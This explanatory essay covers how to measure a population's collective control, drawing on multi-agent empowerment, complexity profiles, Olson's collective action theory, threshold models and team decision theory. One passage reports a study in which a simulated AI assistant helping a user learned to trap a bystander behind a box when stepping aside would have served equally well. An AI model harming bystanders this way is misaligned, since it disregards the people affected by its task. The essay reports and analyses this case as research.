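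Agents that train together often learn to expect particular habits from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do. To address this, one study added joint empowerment to the ordinary reward for completing a task. In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without being told who should go where. With a standard training method, they succeeded 80.5% of the time and had a collision rate of 53.3%. With joint empowerment added, success rose to 95.9% and the collision rate fell to 13.3%. In a driving simulator with three cars, collisions fell from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles. Joint empowerment is low when agents crowd together, because they have fewer places to go, so the agents learned to leave each other room.

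These are large improvements, but the agents all shared one goal and practised together for 25,000 episodes under a training system that could use every agent's observations. Most of the work of coordinating happened in training, before the test began. The experiments are good evidence that joint capacity is a useful target when that work can be done in advance, but a population of strangers usually has no chance to do it.

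When agents pursue only their own empowerment, one can end up dominating another. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simulates two motor-driven pendulums joined by an elastic cord. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one pendulum instead acted to raise the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright even if its own motor was too weak to lift it alone.

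The same conflict appears when an AI system helps one person in a shared space. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of the study of assistants and bystanders, introduced a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. In one, a user starts boxed into a corner while a bystander stands in a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box across the hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The two people were not competing, since both could occupy the goal at once.

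Yang and colleagues moved the key and the goal around to make 110 versions of the layout, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box across. But the researchers designed the original layouts by hand to include a bottleneck, so these results do not indicate how common disempowerment would be in a real home or hospital.

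Their remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment, also helped bystanders reach significantly more goals, at the user's expense. Yang and colleagues call this objective "joint empowerment" too, but it adds two individual capacities rather than measuring the capacity of the pair. The two quantities are probably close on these grids, where each person mostly controls their own position, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant should also count combinations of actions. An assistant that maximised true joint capacity would have a similar drawback, since it could reduce one person's empowerment whenever another's rose by more.

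### What acting together uses up

People who coordinate give up some independence, and there is an exact rule for how much. For two people, the variety of their combined actions plus the coordination between them always equals the variety of their separate actions:

H(A,B) + I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. The left side is 1.918 + 0.082 = 2 when Ann and Ben coordinate slightly to control the counting display, and 1 + 1 = 2 when they always match to control the lamp.

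Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extended this rule to groups of any size. Their *complexity profile* gives the amount of information in a group's behaviour at each scale, where scale is roughly the number of people who act as one. To calculate it, split the group into two parts, then three, and so on until each person is a separate part. At each stage, measure the uncertainty of every part on its own and add the results. Call this total S(n) for n parts, with S(0) = 0. The complexity at scale n is the amount by which the total rises:

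C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1)

C(1) is the information needed to describe what everyone is doing. Splitting a part in two raises the total only if the halves share information, because that information then counts twice. C(2), C(3) and so on therefore pick up behaviour that repeats across more and more people. Adding up all the C(n) cancels every intermediate total and leaves only the last one, in which each person stands alone. This gives the *sum rule*:

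Σ C(n) = Σ H(x)

The right-hand sum, taken over people, depends on how varied each person's behaviour is, not on how people organise themselves. A group can therefore gain complexity at one scale only by losing it at another.

Consider a thousand people who each have one binary choice, with both options equally likely:

| Arrangement | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at scale 100 | Bits at scale 1,000 | Sum over all scales |
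|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone independent | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ten groups of 100, each acting as one | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Everyone acting as one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The ten groups have 10 bits at every scale from 1 to 100, which sums to 10 × 100 = 1,000. Everyone acting as one has 1 bit at every scale from 1 to 1,000, which also sums to 1,000. So the thousand people can make 1,000 small decisions, 10 decisions with a hundred people behind each, or a single decision with everyone behind it.

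Whether people do better working separately or together depends on the task. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (Bar-Yam, Lynch and Bar-Yam, 2018) gives the example of five people who can each learn ten building designs. They could put up 50 kinds of small hut by working separately, or 10 kinds of larger building by working together. If they need a large building, the huts are no substitute. Similarly, a society of people who act entirely separately could not lay a pipeline to bring in water during a drought.

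Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that if each situation calls for a different response, a group must be at least as complex as its environment at every scale. A single national education policy will fail if every town has different needs, and towns that each set their own rules will fail to regulate a corporation that operates in all of them. Being complex enough does not guarantee success, because a group may have a response for every situation and still choose the wrong one.

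The sum rule can make coordination seem to reduce small-scale variety more than it does, because people have many choices and need to coordinate on only a few. If the thousand people had 20 binary choices each and coordinated fully on one of them, they would have 1 bit at scale 1,000 and keep 19,001 of their original 20,000 bits at scale 1, a loss of about 5%.

Avoiding coordination altogether is also risky. Bar-Yam and colleagues argue that a population without large-scale organisation cannot reverse the rise of an organised group within it, because that would take a response on the same scale. They conclude that even a society without a government needs some way of organising itself. The argument is theoretical and assumes that people can organise and that their surroundings do not vary so much at a small scale that large groups break up. But it fits the voting example well, since a thousand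 people who vote together can easily outweigh a much larger number who do not coordinate.

The complexity profile has two limitations as a measure of collective control. First, it describes correlations but not their causes. If it rains on half of all days and a thousand people carry umbrellas exactly when it rains, their behaviour has 1 bit at scale 1,000, even though the weather determines it and they control nothing together. Second, the profile depends on how the analyst divides the group. The ten groups of 100 show 10 bits at scale 100 only if each split separates people who act alike from one another. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept this dependence because there is no single correct way to simplify a description of a large system.

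The sum rule also covers only one coordination cost, the independence that people give up. A thousand people who agree after one email have the same profile as a thousand who need a year of meetings to agree.

### An upper limit

The main objection to joint capacity is that it assumes coordination takes no effort. Some of the patterns of action it allows would require each person to know instantly what millions of others are about to do. Even for one person, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a situation, not to predict what she will do. For a population, that pattern is a plan that nobody may be able to draw up, communicate or persuade people to follow. Team decision theory, the study of people who share a goal but have different information, exists largely because groups cannot make or carry out such plans.

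This matters most when people's ability to coordinate changes. Suppose a government bans public meetings and shuts down the telephone network, but leaves everyone free to vote, work and strike as before. Each combination of votes and strikes would still have the same effect, so joint capacity over those outcomes would not change. But usable collective control might fall sharply, because people could no longer agree on which combination to choose. A measure that misses this drop is a poor guide to how much the public can do.

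Using uncoordinated capacity as a lower limit does not solve the problem. For the hallway lamp, uncoordinated capacity is 1 bit, the same as joint capacity, yet Ann and Ben can still end up in the dark when both flip their switches at once.

Joint capacity is more useful as a test of what is impossible. If the landlord puts the hallway lamp on a timer, the residents' joint capacity over it drops to zero, and they cannot control it however well they coordinate. Voters likewise have no joint capacity over a policy that both candidates in an election have promised. When joint capacity over an outcome is close to zero, the population has lost control of that outcome. When it is high, actions that would produce the outcome exist, but people must still find them and have reason to carry them out.

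## The case that incentives are the main barrier

A group can agree on what it wants and know how to get it, yet do nothing because no member gains by doing their part. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that this is normal for large groups. He thought political scientists of his day had confused a group's reasons for acting with its members' reasons, because they mostly assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, much as one person pursues her own. Olson assumed that everyone agrees on both the goal and the best way to reach it, so any remaining failure had to come from incentives.

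The argument depends on Olson's concept of a public good, which is anything a group cannot feasibly keep from one member once another has it, such as a tariff that protects a whole industry or a wage rise for everyone in a factory. Almost anything people want as a group is a public good for that group. Each member therefore benefits whether or not she helped, and would rather leave the work to others.

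### An hour's work

Suppose an hour of effort costs a member $20 and produces $1,000 of benefit, which the whole group shares equally.

| Members | Worker's share of the benefit | Her net gain from working | The group's net gain from her hour | Each member's net gain if everyone works an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $80 | $980 | $980 |
| 50 | $20 | $0 | $980 | $980 |
| 1,000 | $1 | −$19 | $980 | $980 |

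The last two columns do not change with group size. A member of the large group has as much to gain from everyone's work as a member of the small one, but only $1 of that gain comes from her own hour of work. In a group of more than 50, a member who considers only her own gain will not work.

More generally, a member will provide the good alone if her share of the group's benefit exceeds the ratio of the cost to that benefit, which is 2% here. A large group can therefore still get the good when its members benefit unequally. If one landowner among the thousand receives 5% of the benefit, an hour's work brings her $50, so she works and the other 999 free-ride. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries pay more than their share of the costs of alliances like NATO.

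Small groups also stop working too early. If each extra hour adds less than the one before, a group of ten should continue until an hour adds only $20. But a member who receives a tenth of the benefit stops when an hour adds $200, because their share is then only $20.

Olson sorted groups by what their members can expect of one another. In a *privileged* group, at least one member would gain by providing the good alone. In an *intermediate* group, nobody would, but people notice when someone stops contributing and may stop too, so the good may or may not be provided. In a *latent* group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, and nobody reacts if she withholds it. Olson called such a group latent because it has power that it does not use. Large groups also have higher costs of communication, bargaining and staff, which he counted as a separate obstacle.

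A pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs would give each member a reason to sign, because it would fail without her. But it would also let anyone hold out for a payment, and Olson expected enough people to try this that the deal would collapse.

Olson also claimed that unselfishness would not help. He compared a farmer who cut his output to raise prices for other farmers to a man fighting a flood with a pail, because the effect would be imperceptible. This argument is weak because imperceptible benefits can add up. An hour's work worth $20 might give a thousand people $1 each, and though they may not notice, the total benefit is $1,000. Someone who cared about each of them a fiftieth as much as about herself would do the work. Olson's argument therefore needs people to be fairly selfish as well as rational. He gave better evidence that they are when he observed that no major state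 in modern history had managed to live on voluntary contributions instead of taxes, despite the patriotism that states can draw on.

### Organisations as by-products

Large groups do sometimes organise, which Olson explained by *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. If the thousand members each received a private benefit worth $25 for working their hour, each would come out $6 ahead. The approval of friends can also be a selective incentive, but only where people know one another, so Olson thought that a large group could use social pressure only if it was a federation of small ones.

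This led to his *by-product theory*. A large lobby survives because its organisation also does something else, which either attracts members or allows it to compel them. Trade unions could get employers to hire only union members. The American Medical Association helped doctors to defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. In one survey in Michigan, 89% of doctors received its main journal. University professors made a useful comparison. Their journals and conferences came from separate learned societies, which left their political association with little to sell, and it had nothing like the doctors' influence. (Professors also had less money, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

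Competition is a problem for the theory, because a rival that sold the same journals or legal help without running a lobby would have lower costs and could charge less. Olson accepted this, but replied that most organisations that lobby have some monopoly power, or do political and commercial work that support each other.

Even where it works, the arrangement may not give members much control. Doctors who join for help with lawsuits have little reason to leave when the lobby takes a position they dislike, and Olson thought this might be why many lobbies take positions their own members would not like. A whole population could belong to organisations like this and still not control them.

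### Why the few outorganise the many

The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave an early example of the problem Olson described, quoted in Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). A measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The winner will work hard for it and the losers will barely resist, so it will probably pass.

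Olson found a similar pattern in American lobbying. In an official index from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 lobbying organisations represented business. Most industries contain few firms, and their associations were small. In metal products, 153 of 421 associations had fewer than 20 members. These figures count organisations and are weak evidence of influence. Comparing outcomes within business gives better evidence. Single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers, but business as a whole, a very large group, failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. The firms and their money were the same in both cases, but the broad questions brought out the unions and other large organisations in opposition, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

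What Olson called the forgotten groups, including consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers, were at the other extreme, with strong common interests but no effective lobby. The political scientist Keith Dowding has pointed out that a group can be weak because of its own collective action problem, even if no one has power over it. Electricity companies, for example, may profit from their customers' silence without causing it.

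A measure of collective control should not treat a wide gap between what a population could do and what it does as evidence that somebody has taken control away. The remedy also depends on the cause of the gap. If a company is breaking up its customers' meetings, stopping it may be enough, but removing the company's influence would not help if the customers are leaving the work to one another.

### When a larger group does not mean a smaller share

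The $1,000 example assumes that members divide the benefit, but many political goals don't work that way. A shorter working day, for example, is worth as much to each worker whether a hundred or a million others get it too. If an hour's work brought $100 to every member, however large the group, it would always be worth doing.

John Chamberlin made this objection in 1974, and Oliver and Marwell developed it in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They agreed with Olson about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them. In Oliver and Marwell's example, half the staff of a university department want to use a computer at any time, and anyone who buys a terminal must share it. A department of ten then needs five terminals for full access. A $500 terminal provides a fifth of that, so buying one is worthwhile only for someone who values full access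 at more than $2,500. In a department of 100, the figure is $25,000. But Oliver and Marwell had to invent the rule about sharing, because people can usually keep goods of this kind to themselves. A law is a more typical collective good, and campaigning for one costs about the same however many people it will benefit.

If something costs the same regardless of group size, a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares enough and has enough money to pay for it alone. Suppose one person in a hundred is like this. A group of 10 then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

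Olson had seen this possibility and dismissed it in a footnote. He thought such cases were rare and that the group would get only a minute fraction of the ideal amount anyway. The second point is sound. If each member receives the full benefit and each extra hour brings less than the last, someone working alone stops when the next hour is worth $20 to her. That hour would still be worth $200 to a group of ten and $20,000 to a group of a thousand. The large group gets at least as much as the small one but falls much further short of the ideal amount.

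The claim that larger groups do worse can mean that a group's usable control shrinks as it grows, or that the gap between its joint capacity and its usable control widens. Olson's book conflates the two, but the gap may widen even while usable control increases.

### How fast effort becomes costly

Esteban and Ray showed that larger groups can win even when members divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each person chooses her effort, taking everyone else's as given. The result depends on a number α, which measures how quickly effort becomes more costly. If a person increases her effort by 1%, the cost of her next unit rises by α%. When α is 0, every hour costs the same, and when α is 1, doubling her hours doubles the cost of the next one, so total cost grows with the square of effort.

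Suppose a group becomes ten times as large and the members divide a fixed prize, so each person's reward falls to a tenth. Each member cuts back until the cost of her next unit of effort has also fallen to a tenth. Leaving aside how the other groups respond, this gives:

| α | Each member's effort, compared with before | The group's total effort, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
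| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 316% |

When α is 2, a small cut in hours makes the next hour much less burdensome, so people cut back only a little, and the additional people more than make up for the lost hours. Other groups' responses reduce these changes but do not reverse them.

The general condition also covers prizes that members only partly divide. Let θ be the fraction of a member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows. Larger groups are more likely to win if

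θ + α > 1

If α is 0.6, for example, more than 40% of each member's benefit must be undivided. The divided part shrinks as the group grows, so θ rises towards 1. If each extra hour of effort costs a member even slightly more than the last, and the prize has any undivided part, adding members must eventually help. Olson's conclusion is guaranteed only when α and θ are both 0. The $20 hour example is such a case because every hour costs the same and members divide the whole benefit.

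Esteban and Ray argue that rising costs are normal, because people have limited time and few can borrow freely to pay for a campaign. They expect people who give time, as poorer groups mostly do, to form large groups, and people who give money to form small ones.

The weak point in their result is the assumption that the first moment of effort is no burden, so that everyone always does something, however small the reward. In practice, people usually have to find out about a campaign or travel to a meeting before they can contribute. If that burden outweighs their share of the prize, they will stay at home, as Olson predicted. The model is therefore a better fit for a group whose members are already involved than for one that has yet to form.

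Esteban and Ray find that when the winning group divides the whole prize among its members, people in larger groups are worse off on average, even if their group wins more often, because each receives a smaller share.

### A critical mass

So far the members have mostly been alike. In real groups some people care far more than others or have more to give, and Oliver and Marwell argued that these few, whom they called the *critical mass*, do most of the work. Suppose the users of a shared computer want a $125 program, and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people, however many users there are. If a minority would give much more than the average, it takes fewer, and the number falls as the group grows:

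| Users | Contributors needed, if everyone would give $5 | Contributors needed, if a minority would give much more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 7 |

A larger group has more very generous people, so the most generous few can cover a fixed cost even if the other 9,993 members contribute nothing.

But the seven have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell note that rich people tend to know other rich people, and that residents in the path of a planned road live close together, whereas people who share an interest but are scattered may never meet. Willing people may also have a reason to hide their willingness, since others will expect more of anyone known to care a lot. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* models a group's organisation as a way of collecting this private information, with rules under which members do best by reporting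 honestly and then doing what the organisation asks. It shows that in large groups a very simple voluntary organisation can achieve as much as the best possible scheme.

Oliver and Marwell concede to Olson that thousands of isolated people almost never produce a collective good through small, unnoticeable contributions. They describe their answer as a small-group solution to his large-group problem. This solution gives the small group a lot of discretion. The seven can pay for the program they prefer, and the other users get that one or none. Seven people therefore decide what the population's resources will achieve, although everyone may be better off as a result.

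### Thresholds

A few willing people can also start collective action by making it safer or more attractive for others to join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before she will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for her. In a riot, for instance, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person may join a large riot but not a small one.

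In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, and the riot would end with one rioter.

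Everyone in the two crowds can do the same things with the same effects, so the crowds score the same on every measure of capacity, whether summed, uncoordinated or joint. Their average willingness is also nearly the same. Yet a reporter would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The evenly spaced thresholds make this example unusually fragile, but Granovetter found a similar jump with a more ordinary distribution. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

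Chance also affects how many people riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of them will contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% will contain exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although all the crowds come from the same population.

Real crowds may be steadier than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present, because one impulsive act can fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the chain.

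The problem in Granovetter's crowd differs somewhat from the one in Olson's group, because each new rioter gives the next person more reason to join, whereas a free rider has no more reason to contribute when others do. In the crowd that stalled, two people have a threshold of 2. If they agreed to step forward together, each would see two others acting, the first rioter and their partner, and both would be willing to join. The person with threshold 3 would then join, and eventually so would everyone else. An agreement between two people would thus turn one rioter into a hundred. A similar agreement would not help Olson's thousand members, because each would still lose $19 by keeping a promise to work.

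## The case that communication is the main barrier, even among people who agree

Suppose every one of Olson's thousand members would gladly give up her hour. Free riding would disappear, but the group would still have to find out which jobs needed doing, divide them up, and change the plan whenever somebody learned something new. If a large gap remained between the group's joint capacity and its usable control, incentives could not be the cause.

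Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with teams because they were a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. A *team decision problem* is to choose a rule for each member that specifies what she will do for each thing she might learn. The members can agree on the rules in advance, but each then acts on her own information alone.

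### The easy case

Ann and Ben want to be near each other and near a boat when it lands on a foggy beach. The boat lands at the pier on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. Ann and Ben each have a private estimate of the landing point, also with a typical error of 1 kilometre, and their errors are unrelated. Their penalty is the sum of three squared distances: Ann to the boat, Ben to the boat, and Ann to Ben.

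| What they do | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Both wait at the pier | 2.00 |
| Each goes to their own best guess of the landing point | 1.50 |
| Each follows the best rule for the pair | 1.33 |
| They compare estimates and go to the same place | 0.67 |

Ann's best guess is halfway between the pier and her estimate. But Ben has not seen her estimate, so if she goes that far, she will often end up a long way from him. The best rule is for each of them to go only a third of the way from the pier to their own estimate. Even then, their penalty is twice what it would be if they could talk. Although they agree about everything, they get only half the improvement over waiting at the pier that they could have had by talking.

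Radner proved in 1962 that a class of problems has solutions this simple. The cost must be quadratic with a single lowest point, and the unknown facts and the errors must follow bell curves. The team must also be *static*, which means that nobody's action changes what anyone else observes. *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) explains that under these conditions there is exactly one best set of rules, and each member's action is linear in her signals. For Ann and Ben, "linear" means that each multiplies an estimate by a fixed number, here one third.

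The bowl shape makes the best rules easy to find, because if no member can do better by changing only her own rule, no combination of changes would help either. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) describes this as the central result of Radner's paper. Ann and Ben could therefore reach the best rules by taking turns. If Ben starts by going halfway to his estimate, Ann does best to go 37.5% of the way to hers. Ben's best reply is then 34.4%, and they soon settle at a third. A large team could instead use the method in *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) and solve a set of linear equations, which a computer can do for thousands of members.

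In many shared choices, people who improve their own rules one at a time can get stuck short of the best outcome. For example, Ann and Ben can meet at a café or a station, and both prefer the café. If they already meet at the station, taking turns to improve their rules would leave them there, because neither gains by going to the café alone.

### When an action is also a message

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen kept the quadratic costs and the bell curves, but let one member's action change what the other sees. His problem can be illustrated with a crate on a long dock, at a random distance from the middle with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Ann knows exactly where the crate is and can push it, which costs 0.04 times the square of the distance she moves it. Ben then sees the crate through fog, with a typical error of 1 metre, and must lower a hook onto it. His cost is the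 square of the distance by which he misses.

If x is the crate's position after Ann's push u, and h is where Ben lowers the hook, they want to minimise the average of

0.04u² + (x − h)²

Engineers had reason to expect a linear solution, in which Ann always pushes the crate a fixed fraction of the way towards the middle. Witsenhausen showed that other rules can do better. For the numbers above, which researchers use as a benchmark, the difference is large:

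| Ann's rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Push the crate all the way to the middle | 1.000 |
| Never push | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Push to the nearer of two marks, 5 metres either side of the middle | 0.404 |
| Push to the nearest of a row of marks, 7 metres apart | 0.19 |
| Best rule known in 2012 | 0.167 |

A linear rule squeezes the crate's possible positions closer together but leaves no gaps between them, so Ben still can't tell nearby positions apart through the fog. Marks 7 metres apart leave gaps that a 1-metre error rarely crosses. Ben knows where the marks are and can nearly always tell which one the crate is on, so he learns the crate's position from Ann's push. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) calls this implicit communication.

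The double role of the push makes the best rule very hard to find. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached the cost of 0.167 in the table by computer search. Earlier researchers had found that seven steps worked best and slightly sloping steps beat level ones, according to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025). *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) notes that nobody had yet found the exact optimum, although the problem has only two people who each act once.

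If Ann could telephone Ben and send him just 1.3 bits per crate, averaged over many crates, they could match the best known rule without any pushing. This figure comes from Shannon's theory of how much a message can leave out for a given error. The puzzle is therefore mostly about people who cannot talk, since a little communication removes most of the loss. A bad line removes less of it, and *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) points out that even when people have a separate channel, they need nonlinear rules to use it well.

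### How hard it is to find a plan

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986, in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with a finite number of positions is NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and Athans had already shown that team decision problems in general are NP-hard, even without Witsenhausen's complication, a result that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts with Radner's easy case. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely, as it is for uncoordinated capacity.

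Problems that last for several rounds are harder still, because each member's best action can depend on everything she has seen so far. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between two actions in every round, and each sees a private yes-or-no signal between rounds. Over five rounds, Ann could face any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. A complete plan assigns an action to each situation, so she has 2^31 possible plans, or about 2 billion. Ann and Ben together have about 5 billion billion combinations of plans. With ten rounds, the number of Ann's possible plans has 308 digits.

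Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best plans in problems like this is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed answer in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve all such problems in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, whereas the same claim about NP-hard problems is still a conjecture.

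Most of this difficulty arises because Ann and Ben hold separate information. If they could share every signal freely, and their signals together revealed the full state of the world, a single planner could work backwards from the last round and find the best plan quickly. This is good evidence that communication is a barrier in its own right, since nobody in these problems has any reason to shirk or lie.

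These proofs are much weaker evidence about how badly real publics do, because they concern the hardest cases and the very best plan. A public can settle for a good plan, which can be much easier to find. In the crate example, two people who had never heard of control theory might think of putting marks on the dock, and evenly spaced marks achieve about 98% of the saving that the best known rule makes over linear rules. People can also copy a plan that worked last year or in the next town instead of computing one from scratch.

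In another way, the proofs understate the problem, because they assume that the planner has a complete list of possible situations, with the probability and value of every outcome. A town deciding how to prepare for floods has no such list, and its residents would have to communicate a good deal just to work out what problem they were trying to solve.

### The price of coordination in bits

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) works out how much people in small networks have to tell one another to act together. If nothing outside the group dictates any member's action, the members can produce any pattern of joint behaviour without communicating as they act, by agreeing on it beforehand. They can even appear to act at random together, for example by using the time on a clock to look up their next moves in a shared table.

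Communication becomes necessary when someone has to respond to a fact that others do not know. Suppose chance assigns an action X to Ann, and Ben must choose an action Y that relates to hers in a certain way. Ann must then send at least

R = I(X;Y)

bits per round, where I(X;Y) is the number of bits that Ben's action reveals about Ann's in the pattern they want. With suitable coding over many rounds, this is also enough.

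For example, a household has k chores, and each day Ann draws one at random. If Ben has to help with the same chore, his choice reveals hers exactly, so she must send him log2 k bits. If he only has to choose a different one, his choice narrows hers from k possibilities to k − 1, so she must send him log2(k/(k − 1)) bits.

| Chores | Bits needed to choose a different chore | Bits needed to choose the same chore |
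|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |

With ten chores, Ben would avoid Ann's 90% of the time by choosing at random, so she would need to tell him very little. As the number of options grows, matching takes more communication and avoiding a clash takes less. These figures are averages over many days, and coordinating on a single day takes more communication. For example, if Ben planned to do the first chore unless Ann said she had it, her yes-or-no message would carry 0.47 bits on average, about three times the minimum.

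Default jobs are useful in larger groups too. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must split three chores, one each, and Ann draws hers at random. Ben cleans unless Ann is cleaning, in which case he cooks. Cara shops unless Ann is shopping, in which case she cooks. No two people ever do the same chore, and Ann sends each of the others 0.92 bits. Cuff and colleagues found a slightly better scheme that needs 0.89 bits each.

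The same trick works for a thousand people with a thousand jobs. Everyone has a default job, and Ann is assigned one at random. If she gets someone else's default, that person takes hers, and everyone else keeps their own. Ann needs to send only about 11 bits in total, spread over the other 999 people. If everyone had to do the same job as Ann, she would need to send each person 10 bits, or nearly 10,000 in total, unless she could broadcast a single message to all of them.

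The route that messages take also matters. Bloch and Kliewer (2013), in *Strong Coordination over a Line Network*, studied three guards who patrol a border and pass messages down a line. Suppose each guard moves left or right and should match the guard next to them 90% of the time. If messages go from the first guard to the second and then to the third, the two links need 0.53 and 0.32 bits per move. If they go from the first to the third and then back to the second, each link needs 0.53 bits, because the third guard has to relay details that only the second uses. These figures assume that all three guards already share a source of random numbers. Without it, the simple method of describing every earlier move would take about 2.5 bits in total.

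All these amounts are tiny compared with what a telephone carries, so the number of bits is rarely the obstacle between two people. The amounts grow when many people each hold a piece of the relevant information. If each of a million people knows one yes-or-no fact that should affect what everyone else does, each has to take in 999,999 bits. People must also have agreed on a code and be listening for it, which the formulas don't account for.

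### Signalling through moves that count

Sometimes people can communicate only through the actions they are trying to coordinate. Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman studied how much an informed player can tell a partner under this restriction in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003), and developed the theory further in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006). In their best-known example, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Before each toss, Ann and Ben simultaneously guess the result, and they win the round if both are right. Ann has seen the whole sequence of results in advance, while Ben knows only the earlier results and guesses. They can agree on a strategy before Ann sees the sequence, but afterwards she can communicate with him only through her guesses.

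If Ann always guesses correctly, Ben learns nothing about later tosses, and they win half the time. To do better, she sometimes has to guess wrong on purpose. One simple plan is to group the rounds in pairs. In the first round of each pair, Ann gives the result of the second toss as her guess, and Ben copies it in the second round. They always win the second round and win the first a quarter of the time, so they win 62.5% of rounds on average.

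*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a better plan that uses blocks of three tosses. During each block, Ann tells Ben which side will come up more often in the next one, and he guesses that side all three times, so he is right at least twice. If one toss goes the other way, they will lose that round whatever Ann does, so she can use her guess to tell Ben about the next block without giving up a win. She has to risk a round they would have won only when all three tosses are the same. This plan wins 17/24 of the time, or about 71%.

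The best possible winning rate is about 81%. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a general condition from which one can derive it. Let X be the coin, A Ann's guess and B Ben's guess. Then

H(A | X,B) ≥ I(X;B)

The right side is the information about the coin that Ben's guesses use. The left side is how much Ann's guesses still vary once the coin and Ben's guess are known, which is the most information she can send about later rounds. Ben cannot use more information than Ann sends. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, Wittur (2018) calls this principle the key feature of the players' strategies.

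Adding H(X | B), Ben's remaining uncertainty about the coin, to both sides gives

H(X,A | B) ≥ H(X) = 1

Whatever Ben guesses, the coin and Ann's guess can combine in four ways. In one of them both agree with Ben, and the pair wins. The other three are losses. If the pair wins a share x of the rounds, the left side is largest when the three kinds of loss are equally common, and it is then H(x) + (1 − x) log2 3. Winning more often reduces this variety, so the best x is the point at which it has fallen to exactly 1:

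H(x) + (1 − x) log2 3 = 1

The solution is x ≈ 0.8107. At that rate, H(x) is 0.70 and the other term is 0.30.

Under the best strategy, Ann guesses wrong on purpose in about 13% of rounds and Ben guesses wrong by accident in about 13%, with some overlap. Her guesses carry 0.45 bits per round to him. More than a quarter of that comes from rounds in which Ben is about to guess wrong, which they will lose whatever she guesses. Over a telephone line she could send a full bit per round, and they would always win. Signalling through their moves raises their winning rate above one half by about 62% as much as the telephone line would. Cuff and Zhao also showed that the best winning rate stays the same if Ben never finds out how the coin landed, although the players then need a different strategy.

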